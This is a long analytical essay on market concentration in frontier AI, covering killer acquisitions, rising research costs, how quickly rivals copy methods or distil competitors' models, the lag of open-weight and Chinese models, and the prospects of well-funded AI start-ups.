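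Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, looked for two signs of patent races in drug research, another field where such races seem likely, and found neither. If companies were racing for a single prize, a rise in one company's spending might lead the others to raise theirs, and its success would leave less for them to discover. But when one company increased its spending unexpectedly, the others did not follow. Spending on the same kind of programme was only weakly related across companies after accounting for changes that affected everyone, such as a new scientific opportunity. A company's research was also more productive when its rivals were doing well, which suggests that they were learning from each other.

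Cockburn and Henderson don't claim to have ruled out strategic behaviour, since some race models are consistent with almost any pattern of spending. They also studied only the search for promising drugs, and the later clinical trials may be more of a race. Still, their finding is a reason not to assume that several firms are racing just because they all spend heavily. AI companies that all buy more chips in the same year may be reacting to the same scaling law or the same surge in demand.

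AI may nevertheless be more of a race than drug discovery. Several companies can sell different drugs for the same disease, and a patent makes an invention public. Drug research also splits into separate paths, since a better heart drug does not help a company compete in cancer drugs. In Sutton's theory, this separation lowers the minimum level of concentration. A better language model, by contrast, can improve a developer's position in nearly everything it sells.

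Incumbents can also buy a promising rival. In the pre-emption example, an incumbent gained by buying a new method even if it never meant to use it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for such cases among more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies. One example is Questcor, which had a monopoly with Acthar, a drug for infantile spasms. In 2013 the company bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

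To find out how common this is, they compared projects bought by a company with a competing drug and projects bought by a company without one. They counted two drugs as competing if they treated the same kind of condition and worked the same way. Development was 23.4 percent less likely to continue if the buyer had a competing drug, although the two groups had looked similar before the purchase. The difference was concentrated in markets with few competitors and among buyers whose own patents had many years left.

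Other explanations fit the data less well. Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern when the target had only one drug, which counts against the idea that buyers were just dropping their new acquisition's weaker projects. Only 22 percent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive, so it is less likely that buyers wanted the scientists. Deals between competitors also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the US competition authorities.

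Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions. So most purchases had some other purpose, even in an industry with a strong motive for killer acquisitions. Their overall effect on innovation is unclear, because the prospect of selling to an incumbent can also encourage people to start new projects.

The motive is weaker in frontier AI, which has several competing leaders. Suppressing a method would also be harder than shelving a drug, because a drug's buyer gets the rights to it, while an AI researcher can leave and use the same idea elsewhere. A buyer of an AI start-up is more likely to want its researchers.

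### Rising research costs

An entrant that survives its first generation has to pay for the next one, which may cost more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's article on a draft of the paper, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reported that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the effort needed to keep up the same pace doubles about every ten years.

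Suppose each firm must spend $10 billion a year on research to keep up, and the industry can afford $60 billion a year in total, enough for six firms. If research productivity falls at this rate for twenty years, each firm must spend about $40 billion a year to keep up, and the same $60 billion supports only one. The industry could keep all six if its research budget also grew fourfold, or if customers accepted slower progress.

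The hard disk industry also consolidated, from a dozen global manufacturers to three between 1996 and 2015, according to Igami and Uetake (2016). Mergers certainly contributed, and rising research costs may not have been the main cause. Igami and Uetake's simulations suggest that competition authorities should start blocking mergers once only five firms remain.

Research costs in AI seem to be rising much faster than they did in chips. In Barnett's catalogue, the compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, although cheaper chips offset some of that. But sales are growing very quickly too, so the industry may still support several frontier developers. If sales growth slowed before research costs did, the weaker developers would struggle to fund their research. Moore's law also measures progress along one established path. A new path could be much cheaper to start,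 as the transformer was.

### Where entrants won

Entrants did best in hard disks and lithography, when the product changed in a way that made incumbents hesitate or misled them. In disks, incumbents hesitated mainly because they had old sales to protect, and entrants could afford to build the new product without first making the old one. In lithography, incumbents spent the money but designed the new machines with habits learned from the old ones. A method that only made existing AI models cheaper to train would not change the product itself, so it would give the leaders much less reason to hesitate.

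After the Bell settlement, smaller companies gained where they could both use Bell's inventions and reach customers. In processors, a follower with access to the leader's technology caught up for a while, but the outside firms that tried to enter failed. The drug studies are less informative about who wins, because they compare large companies with each other and follow projects after an acquisition.

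These cases probably make entry look more common than it is. Igami chose hard disks because they were already the standard example of new firms displacing old ones, and Henderson chose an industry known for its upheavals. The cases can show how an incumbent loses, but not how often. The disk entrants' success was also brief, since most disappeared within about ten years.

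## How quickly can rivals copy a new algorithm?

A developer that finds a better method profits most while its rivals are still using the old one. Economists use the term appropriability for how much of the gains from an invention its inventor can keep. If rivals can copy a method within weeks, the firm with the most compute stays ahead. If copying takes years, an inventor with little compute has time to train a better model, sell it and buy more chips.

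Ho and others estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a firm whose methods were always a year ahead of everyone else's could match a rival with roughly 2.8 times its compute. A one-month lead would make up for only about 9 percent more compute. The firm would need a lead of about two years and three months to match a rival with ten times its compute.

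A breakthrough can be worth much more than a year of ordinary progress, but the inventor needs time to use it. Suppose a start-up finds a method with a tenfold gain and takes three months to train a model with it. If rivals learn the method after one month and also train for three, the start-up has the better model to itself for one month. If they learn nothing until the model comes out, then spend four months working out the method and three months training, the start-up has the better model to itself for seven months.

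### Papers, people and hints

A method spreads fastest when its developer publishes it. DeepSeek has published several of its best ideas, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and firms with far more chips than DeepSeek can use them too. Epoch AI points out that large laboratories still follow the academic literature for this reason. But the leading American developers keep many of their own methods secret.

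Followers can learn secret methods by hiring the people who know them. These hires also know which experiments failed, information that papers rarely include. But hiring favours rich firms because they pay more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people leave rich laboratories for poorer ones, but others move the opposite way, especially from universities. Methods also spread through gossip among researchers, which probably helps the companies clustered around San Francisco more than those elsewhere.

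Rivals can also reconstruct a method from a partial description. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but described its design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without knowing AlphaFold 2's detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained the system. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train.

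Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024 and showed users only summaries of its reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a tenth as many as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than these intervals.

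Both cases suggest that knowing something is possible saves rivals a lot of work, because they can concentrate on an approach that they know will succeed. The o1 case matters more here because reasoning models are the best candidate for a recent algorithmic breakthrough at the frontier. OpenAI kept the method to itself for less than a year. However, anyone could see that o1 worked through a problem before answering, while a better way of choosing training data might leave no such clue. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about methods that rivals copied than about ones that are still secret.

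Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leader can also copy the follower's ideas. Epoch AI cites an economic study of other industries, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. That benefit is substantial but hard to convert into an equivalent amount of compute.

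### Training on a rival's answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without knowing how the developer produced them, by using distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In the original technique, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually show customers only the finished text, so rivals train on that instead.

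Copying can take surprisingly little text. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes the case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

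DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. The table shows some of the results Epoch AI collected. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
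| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest lost more than half of it. The compute savings also depended on the subject. Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match the students' scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times as much to match their scores on an easier mathematics test.

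There is little evidence on how much distillation helps with broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

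Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking, because the student mainly learns what the teacher can already do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A follower probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. A leader can also keep its strongest model for itself or for selected customers.

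Other barriers have been easy to get around. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Yet Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, made through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP. The companies could conceal their identity by sending requests to American models through intermediaries called "transfer stations". When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day.

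A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic's figures give some support to the second view. It attributed 28.8 million exchanges with its models to Alibaba and 13 million to MiniMax, but only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that had come closest to the American frontier in early 2025. This evidence is weak because the counts cover different periods and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

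### How far behind are the followers?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, which are the numerical values set during training. Anyone can then run the model, study its design or train it further, although the weights do not reveal the training data or the experiments that led to the final design. Rivals cannot count on these releases continuing. Alibaba does not release the weights of its best models, and Meta has wavered about releasing its own.

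The lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a leader's advantage lasts. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Date | What the estimate compares with earlier closed models | Lag |
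|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models, many tests (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many tests (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public and private tests (CAISI) | 8 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cyber capabilities (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
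| December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days |

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models from two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it was level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA, close to the 96 percent of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent on a private programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

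Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows a similar pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Followers are therefore probably further behind on difficult, unfamiliar tasks than their public scores suggest. The gap is even larger if leaders have stronger models they haven't released.

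Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. That is a shorter lag than their shortage of compute would suggest. If compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would then be more than ten months behind. A lag of three to eight months corresponds to a two- to sixfold shortage, so the followers have apparently made up a factor of between two and five. Distillation or good methods of their own could explain this.

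The leaders also lose more business to rivals a few months behind them than they used to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

### The crackdown of 2026

In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese laboratories from renting large numbers of American chips abroad. Its new rule requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre outside the United States if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Nvidia chips outside China had reportedly been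 crucial to developing Kimi K3.

The first reported effects are delays. Insiders say Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but is now aiming for the end of the year, and may need until early 2027 or later. They also say the interval between Moonshot's leading models could grow from six months to a year or more if the company loses all access to foreign compute. Cornelißen attributes the delays to protection against distillation as well as to the chip rules.

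The lag has not clearly grown yet. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro dates from early December, but Moonshot probably did most of the work on that model before the new rule. If Chinese models do fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of less distillation from the effect of fewer chips, because the two restrictions arrived so close together. Fewer chips alone could have a large effect. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

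### Will small developers catch up anyway?

Even a developer that never increases its budget can train better models each year, because chips and methods improve. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that such "meek" models will eventually come close to the best ones, even if the leaders increase their spending exponentially.

In their scaling law, the avoidable loss is A × C^(−α), where C is compute, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. Both developers start with a budget of $1,000, which buys C₀ = 10²⁰ operations. Each year hardware becomes g_h = 1.4 times as cost-effective and methods become g_a = 2.8 times as efficient, for everyone. The leader also multiplies its spending by g_i = 3.57. After t years, the difference in loss is

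gap = A × [(g_a × g_h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_a × g_h × g_i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

The table applies this formula with their values.

| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

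The leader's advantage grows for a little over three years, then shrinks. By then the leader has removed most of its avoidable loss, so further spending gains it little, while the small developer can still improve a lot. After ten years the leader spends 340,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half what it was at the peak.

The timing is uncertain, and the gap peaks after about ten years under an older scaling law in which loss falls more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had come much closer to the best ones on the MMLU-Pro test. But when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that the argument covers reinforcement learning and artificial training data, because models trained in these ways can learn things that are not in human text.

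A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original paper, shows that the conclusion depends on how people measure capability. If a measure has an upper limit, such as a score of 100 percent, and both developers keep improving towards it, the gap between them shrinks to nothing.

On a measure with no upper limit, the gap between a small developer and the leader may never close. If the small developer's effective compute grows as a^t and the leader's as b^t, where b is larger than a, the logarithms of their compute grow as t × log a and t × log b. The difference between these logarithms keeps increasing, so the gap widens on a measure that grows like log C. Their ratio settles at log b / log a, and taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference,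 so a measure that grows like log log C leaves a permanent gap. Provided that an unbounded measure's growth is regular enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. Very few useful measures would grow that slowly, since raising compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations increases log log C by only about 0.7.

For customers with long tasks, a small developer's model can fall further behind the leader's even as the gap in accuracy per step narrows. A model that makes an error on 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without one. At 0.1 percent, it can manage about 690. Suppose the small developer's model starts at 1 percent and the leader's at 0.1 percent, and some years later they reach 0.1 and 0.001 percent. The gap in accuracy per step has shrunk from 0.9 to about 0.1 percentage points, but the leader's model can now complete tasks 100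 times as long as the small developer's can, up from 10 times.

The same two models can look close together or far apart depending on the measure. *China Daily* reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap had fallen to around 3 percent. If that meant scores of 94 and 97 percent, the better model would make half as many errors as the other.

Fogelson and colleagues expect small developers to catch up in some uses and leaders to stay ahead in others. A chess program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people has no reason to pay for a stronger one. A company that wants an AI to run a project for months may always pay for the best one. If only the best product gets the contract, the leader can keep winning even as its advantage becomes tiny.

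Both papers assume that algorithmic progress reaches everyone, and a shift from scaling to algorithms would test that assumption. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that small developers could improve much more slowly if leaders kept their innovations secret. The gap on bounded measures would still close eventually as long as some progress kept spreading, but it might take much longer.

Under the formula, the gap after ten years would be roughly 0.09 if new methods were shared immediately and 0.13 if each year's methods reached the small developer two years late. If no new methods ever reached it, the gap would be 0.49, and the small developer would be catching up only through better hardware.

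A delay of six months, which is closer to the lags observed so far, would raise the small developer's avoidable loss by only about 8 percent. But followers kept those lags short partly by studying and distilling models that the leaders were selling. A leader that used its best model only inside the company would give followers nothing to distil and far fewer hints.

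## Do startups founded on new ideas displace the leaders?

Investors have put a lot of money into start-ups outside the leading laboratories, hoping that one will find the next important method. These start-ups, often called neolabs, are founded to pursue AI research ideas before they have a product or much revenue.

The largest count of neolabs comes from Leonis Capital, a venture capital firm, which found 119 that had raised a total of $94.3 billion since 2024, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Only 16 of them disclosed any revenue. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts just over 40, which raised about $40 billion. Leonis uses a broader definition that includes makers of humanoid robots, companies that search for new drugs, and Mistral, a French developer with about $400 million in annual revenue. Both firms invest in AI start-ups,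 so both gain if neolabs look important.

Radical Ventures puts the funding of neolabs pursuing general intelligence at $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the frontier laboratories. That $15 billion is much smaller than Leonis's total, but it is more relevant to who leads the frontier. Even Leonis's total would cover only about two years and four months of compute spending at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026.

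A high valuation is weak evidence that a neolab has found something. Leonis points out that investors have no equivalent of a drug company's clinical trials, so they go by the founders' reputations, the researchers who join and the enthusiasm of other investors. Mistral and the robotics company Skild were both valued at $14 billion, although Skild had disclosed revenue of only $30 million.

### What are they betting on?

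Most neolabs aim at a particular weakness of present language models. The table gives the main research bets that Radical Ventures describes.

| Bet | What the company wants to change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Learn from video, sensors and action, and predict what an environment will do next | World Labs, AMI |
| Continual learning | Let a model go on learning after its training ends, without losing what it knew | Core Automation, Adaption Labs |
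| Reinforcement learning in simulators | Learn by trial and error instead of from human text | Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection |
| Diffusion | Write a whole block of text at once and refine it, instead of one token at a time | Inception Labs |
| Energy-based models | Score complete answers against a set of constraints and search for the best | Logical Intelligence |
| Self-improvement | Have models propose and test changes to their own design | Recursive, Inherent |

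The main benefit of diffusion would be faster answers. If it worked, the leaders might still keep customers by selling their old models at a lower price. A model that learned while in use would be harder to compete with, because current models stay fixed once training ends. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to work on this kind of continual learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But if continual learning worked as an addition to a language model, the leaders could add it to theirs.

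World models are further from the leaders' expertise in text, so that expertise would help them less. But the first customers might be robot makers, in which case the inventor would win a new market without taking the leaders' existing market.

Some startups are developing methods that would be worth most to the incumbents. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with less data and get more work out of each chip. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation with a couple of dozen people and no product. One of its founders has said that a 10 percent improvement in every chip's performance would be very valuable. That improvement would be worth ten times as much to a company with ten times as many chips, which gives the startup a reason to sell its method to a large laboratory instead of competing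 with it.

### Four neolabs in late 2026

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, has gone furthest in putting research before products. It raised $1 billion within four months of its founding in 2024 and had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Two months later, Rojas reported that the company had released no research and no product.

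In July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia that would give it about ten times as much compute. NVIDIA (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." Nvidia did not disclose the size of its investment, but *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites reports of about $5 billion. So even the best-known advocate of an age of research now needs many more chips. Nvidia invested after seeing SSI's unpublished work, so the investment is somewhat better evidence that the research is promising than a founder's reputation would be, although Nvidia also gains a customer.

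Thinking Machines Lab, founded in February 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, has released more than most such startups. Its main source of revenue is Tinker, a service for customising models, according to Fortune (2026). In July it released its first large model, Inkling, which the company's *Inkling* (2026) describes as a mixture-of-experts transformer with 975 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The model therefore uses the industry's standard design. The company released a smaller successor, Inkling 2 Small, in November, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*.

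Thinking Machines Lab is becoming a real business but isn't getting close to the frontier. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* reports annual revenue of more than $100 million, about an eight-hundredth of Anthropic's. The company's model, Inkling, scores about 25 on Artificial Analysis' index, while a model needs about 52 to make the top ten. FutureSearch gives the company a 6 percent chance of getting a model into the top ten before 2028. The company has said that Inkling was not meant to be the strongest model.

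Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. Leonis classes world models as research that is both expensive to test and slow to sell, so a lack of revenue would be weak evidence against the idea.

Discovery Loop is the newest of the four. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three long-time Google colleagues, and it plans to start by automating machine-learning research. In *Our Seed Round* (2026), Dean writes that the company has raised $1.2 billion, hired 43 people and run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. He also writes that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, but he gives no measurements to support the comparison. The company has begun sharing early results with a few other companies, but HedgeCo Insights' *Jeff Dean’s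 Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) notes that its commercial plans remain undefined.

Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would let it test a great many ideas, but not train the largest models. Radical Ventures finds that compute typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending. If Discovery Loop spent $600 million on rented chips over two years, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each, it could run roughly 11,000 to 23,000 of them. The data centre that Anthropic rented from xAI has the equivalent of about 300,000.

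### What happened to the transformer

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI trained its first GPT model on the same design a year later. Google later obtained a patent on the transformer, but that did not stop OpenAI from using it. According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI then committed to the unproven idea that a large enough network trained on enough data would develop abilities that smaller, more carefully designed systems lacked. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had the mass market largely to itself for a while.

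Google used transformers, which it had invented, to improve search and translation, and it built chatbots that it did not release to the public. A chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced searches, and therefore advertisements, so the replacement effect could explain some of Google's hesitation. But Google also had reason to fear that a chatbot would make embarrassing mistakes, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each motive mattered.

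All eight of the paper's authors eventually left Google. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells models to businesses, and Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

The case is good evidence that an inventor can lose most of the benefit of an idea, but here a start-up, OpenAI, copied the idea from the incumbent, Google. OpenAI took the lead by scaling up before Google did, using Microsoft's money and data centres from 2019. It could do so because training runs were still cheap. By Radical Ventures' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion before ChatGPT appeared. Google's later recovery shows that an incumbent with enough chips can be several years late and still return to the frontier.

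### Compete or cooperate?

A start-up with a good idea can compete with the incumbents, license the idea to one of them, or sell itself. The economists Joshua Gans, David Hsu and Scott Stern studied this choice in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (2002), using a survey of more than a hundred start-ups.

A start-up and an incumbent can usually both gain from a deal, because it spares the start-up the cost of entering the market and keeps prices from falling. But the start-up must reveal its idea to sell it, and the incumbent may then take the idea without paying.

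Suppose, as in the earlier example of pre-emption, that a monopoly is worth 100 and two competitors would earn 30 each. If entering costs the start-up 20, competing leaves it with 10 and the incumbent with 30. A deal preserves the 100, which is 60 more than they would have in total if they competed. If they split that gain equally, the start-up gets 40. It should negotiate as long as the chance of losing the idea is below 75 percent, because a 25 percent chance of 40 is worth 10, the same as competing. If entry cost nothing, the start-up would get 30 by competing and 50 from a deal, so it should negotiate only if the risk is below 40 percent.

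The survey results fit this reasoning. Startups were more likely to cooperate if they had patents, which make it safer to reveal an idea, and if they would have had to build expensive assets to compete. Venture-backed startups were also more likely to cooperate, perhaps because investors can introduce them to buyers and protect their reputation for fair dealing.

In AI these conditions conflict. Frontier developers need very expensive assets, which favours a deal, but patents have not kept rivals from using important methods, so revealing one is risky. SSI partly avoided this risk by showing its work to Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and has less reason than a rival laboratory to copy a training method. Nvidia is also the most active investor in the field, with stakes in 34 of the 119 companies that Leonis Capital counted. If many neolabs succeed, the model market could therefore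 become less concentrated but more dependent on one chip supplier.

### When the buyer wants the people

If an idea is mostly in researchers' heads, a larger firm can get it by hiring them. Leonis calls the neolab boom an auction for the few thousand people who could credibly lead a near-frontier training run. A high valuation helps a start-up recruit them, because its shares have to compete with the leaders' offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

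The leaders can still win people back. Three of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and the company's talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation then collapsed, according to FutureSearch. A fourth prominent researcher, Lilian Weng, left for OpenAI in July. Thinking Machines survived, and Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that by September it was discussing a new $5 billion to $6 billion investment, about half of it from Nvidia.

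In a hire-and-license deal, a larger firm hires a startup's leaders and many of its staff and pays to license its technology, without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, for a reported $650 million. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. In August, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer at Google seven years earlier.

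These deals return money to investors and make founding a neolab less risky, but they also remove a possible challenger. In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That reasoning makes sense for a single weak start-up, but it would also let a large firm hire promising teams one at a time, before any of them became a serious rival.

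### Cloud partners

A start-up that stays independent still needs another company's data centres. OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of these three partnerships. The cloud companies received a share of the developers' revenue and some consultation and control rights, and the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor's technology. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

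The British authority looked at the same three partnerships and decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation.

Events since then suggest that a partnership can strengthen a rival as well as control one. Counterpoint Research estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each earn far more from AI models than Microsoft or Google does. Google's parent company, Alphabet, still went on to invest in Discovery Loop, so it will share in the profits if its former employees succeed.

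### Can the leaders outscale any new idea?

The most serious argument against the neolabs is that, even if they have the best ideas, a firm with large data centres can copy a new method and run it on chips it already has while the inventor is still trying to get chips. The leaders are not tied to old methods, since the same chips can usually run new ones. Reasoning models spread through the industry in this way within months. *The AI Neolab Wild West*, by the venture capital firm NEA, says that developers of open-weight models have reproduced every architectural advance of the past three years.

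Whether the start-up that invented the method finishes training first depends on how long it has to wait for chips. Suppose training takes three months for either side, and a leader can start as soon as it has worked out the method. The table shows how long the start-up would have to keep its method secret to finish first.

| Start-up's wait for chips | Its model is ready after | Secrecy needed if copying takes four months | Secrecy needed if copying takes two weeks |
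|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 8 months | 11.5 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 2 months | 5.5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | none | 2.5 months |

The top row is closest to recent experience. SSI expects to take up to a year to increase its compute tenfold. In early 2026, Thinking Machines agreed with Nvidia to install at least a gigawatt of new systems, the first of which should arrive in early 2027. Even if a start-up finishes its model first, a leader may soon train a larger one with the same method.

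Defenders of the neolabs can reply that researchers who start companies can now raise money very quickly. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion within four months of its founding, and Radical Ventures says neolab funding has been doubling every two quarters. Investors do not need most of these companies to succeed, because the returns from one that reached the frontier could cover the losses on all the others.

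But start-ups need more than money, and Radical Ventures itself thinks the real constraint is now guaranteed access to compute over several years. Scaling an idea also costs far more than proving it. FutureSearch estimates that the compute in Thinking Machines' gigawatt costs about $50 billion, some 40 times what Discovery Loop has raised. Investors may hesitate at that price. Leonis calculates that if a laboratory is already valued at $32 billion and needs another $15 billion before it has a product, it would have to become worth nearly $400 billion to return ten times an investor's money.

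Cheaper rented compute would help the neolabs more than another large funding round. Rental prices for chips had begun to fall by December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, and the head of the start-up Luma AI called this a "welcome correction". If a neolab could rent a large cluster within three months, even a fast imitator would have trouble building a first model before it did. But the leaders can rent the same chips, and they have revenue to pay for them.

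On present evidence, the outscaling argument holds for ideas that become public early, but not for every idea. It has not been properly tested, because no neolab has yet shown publicly that it has a method much better than the leaders' own. SSI may provide a test. It has kept its research private for two years and is getting its chips before it reveals a product, as a start-up should if it expects larger firms to copy it.

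## Does AI that does research widen the leader's advantage?

A neolab's main asset is a small group of researchers with unusually good ideas. That asset would lose much of its value if AI research were automated, with AI systems inventing and testing better AI. A laboratory could then do more research by running more copies of a better model, so the firm with the best unreleased model and the most chips would probably invent fastest.

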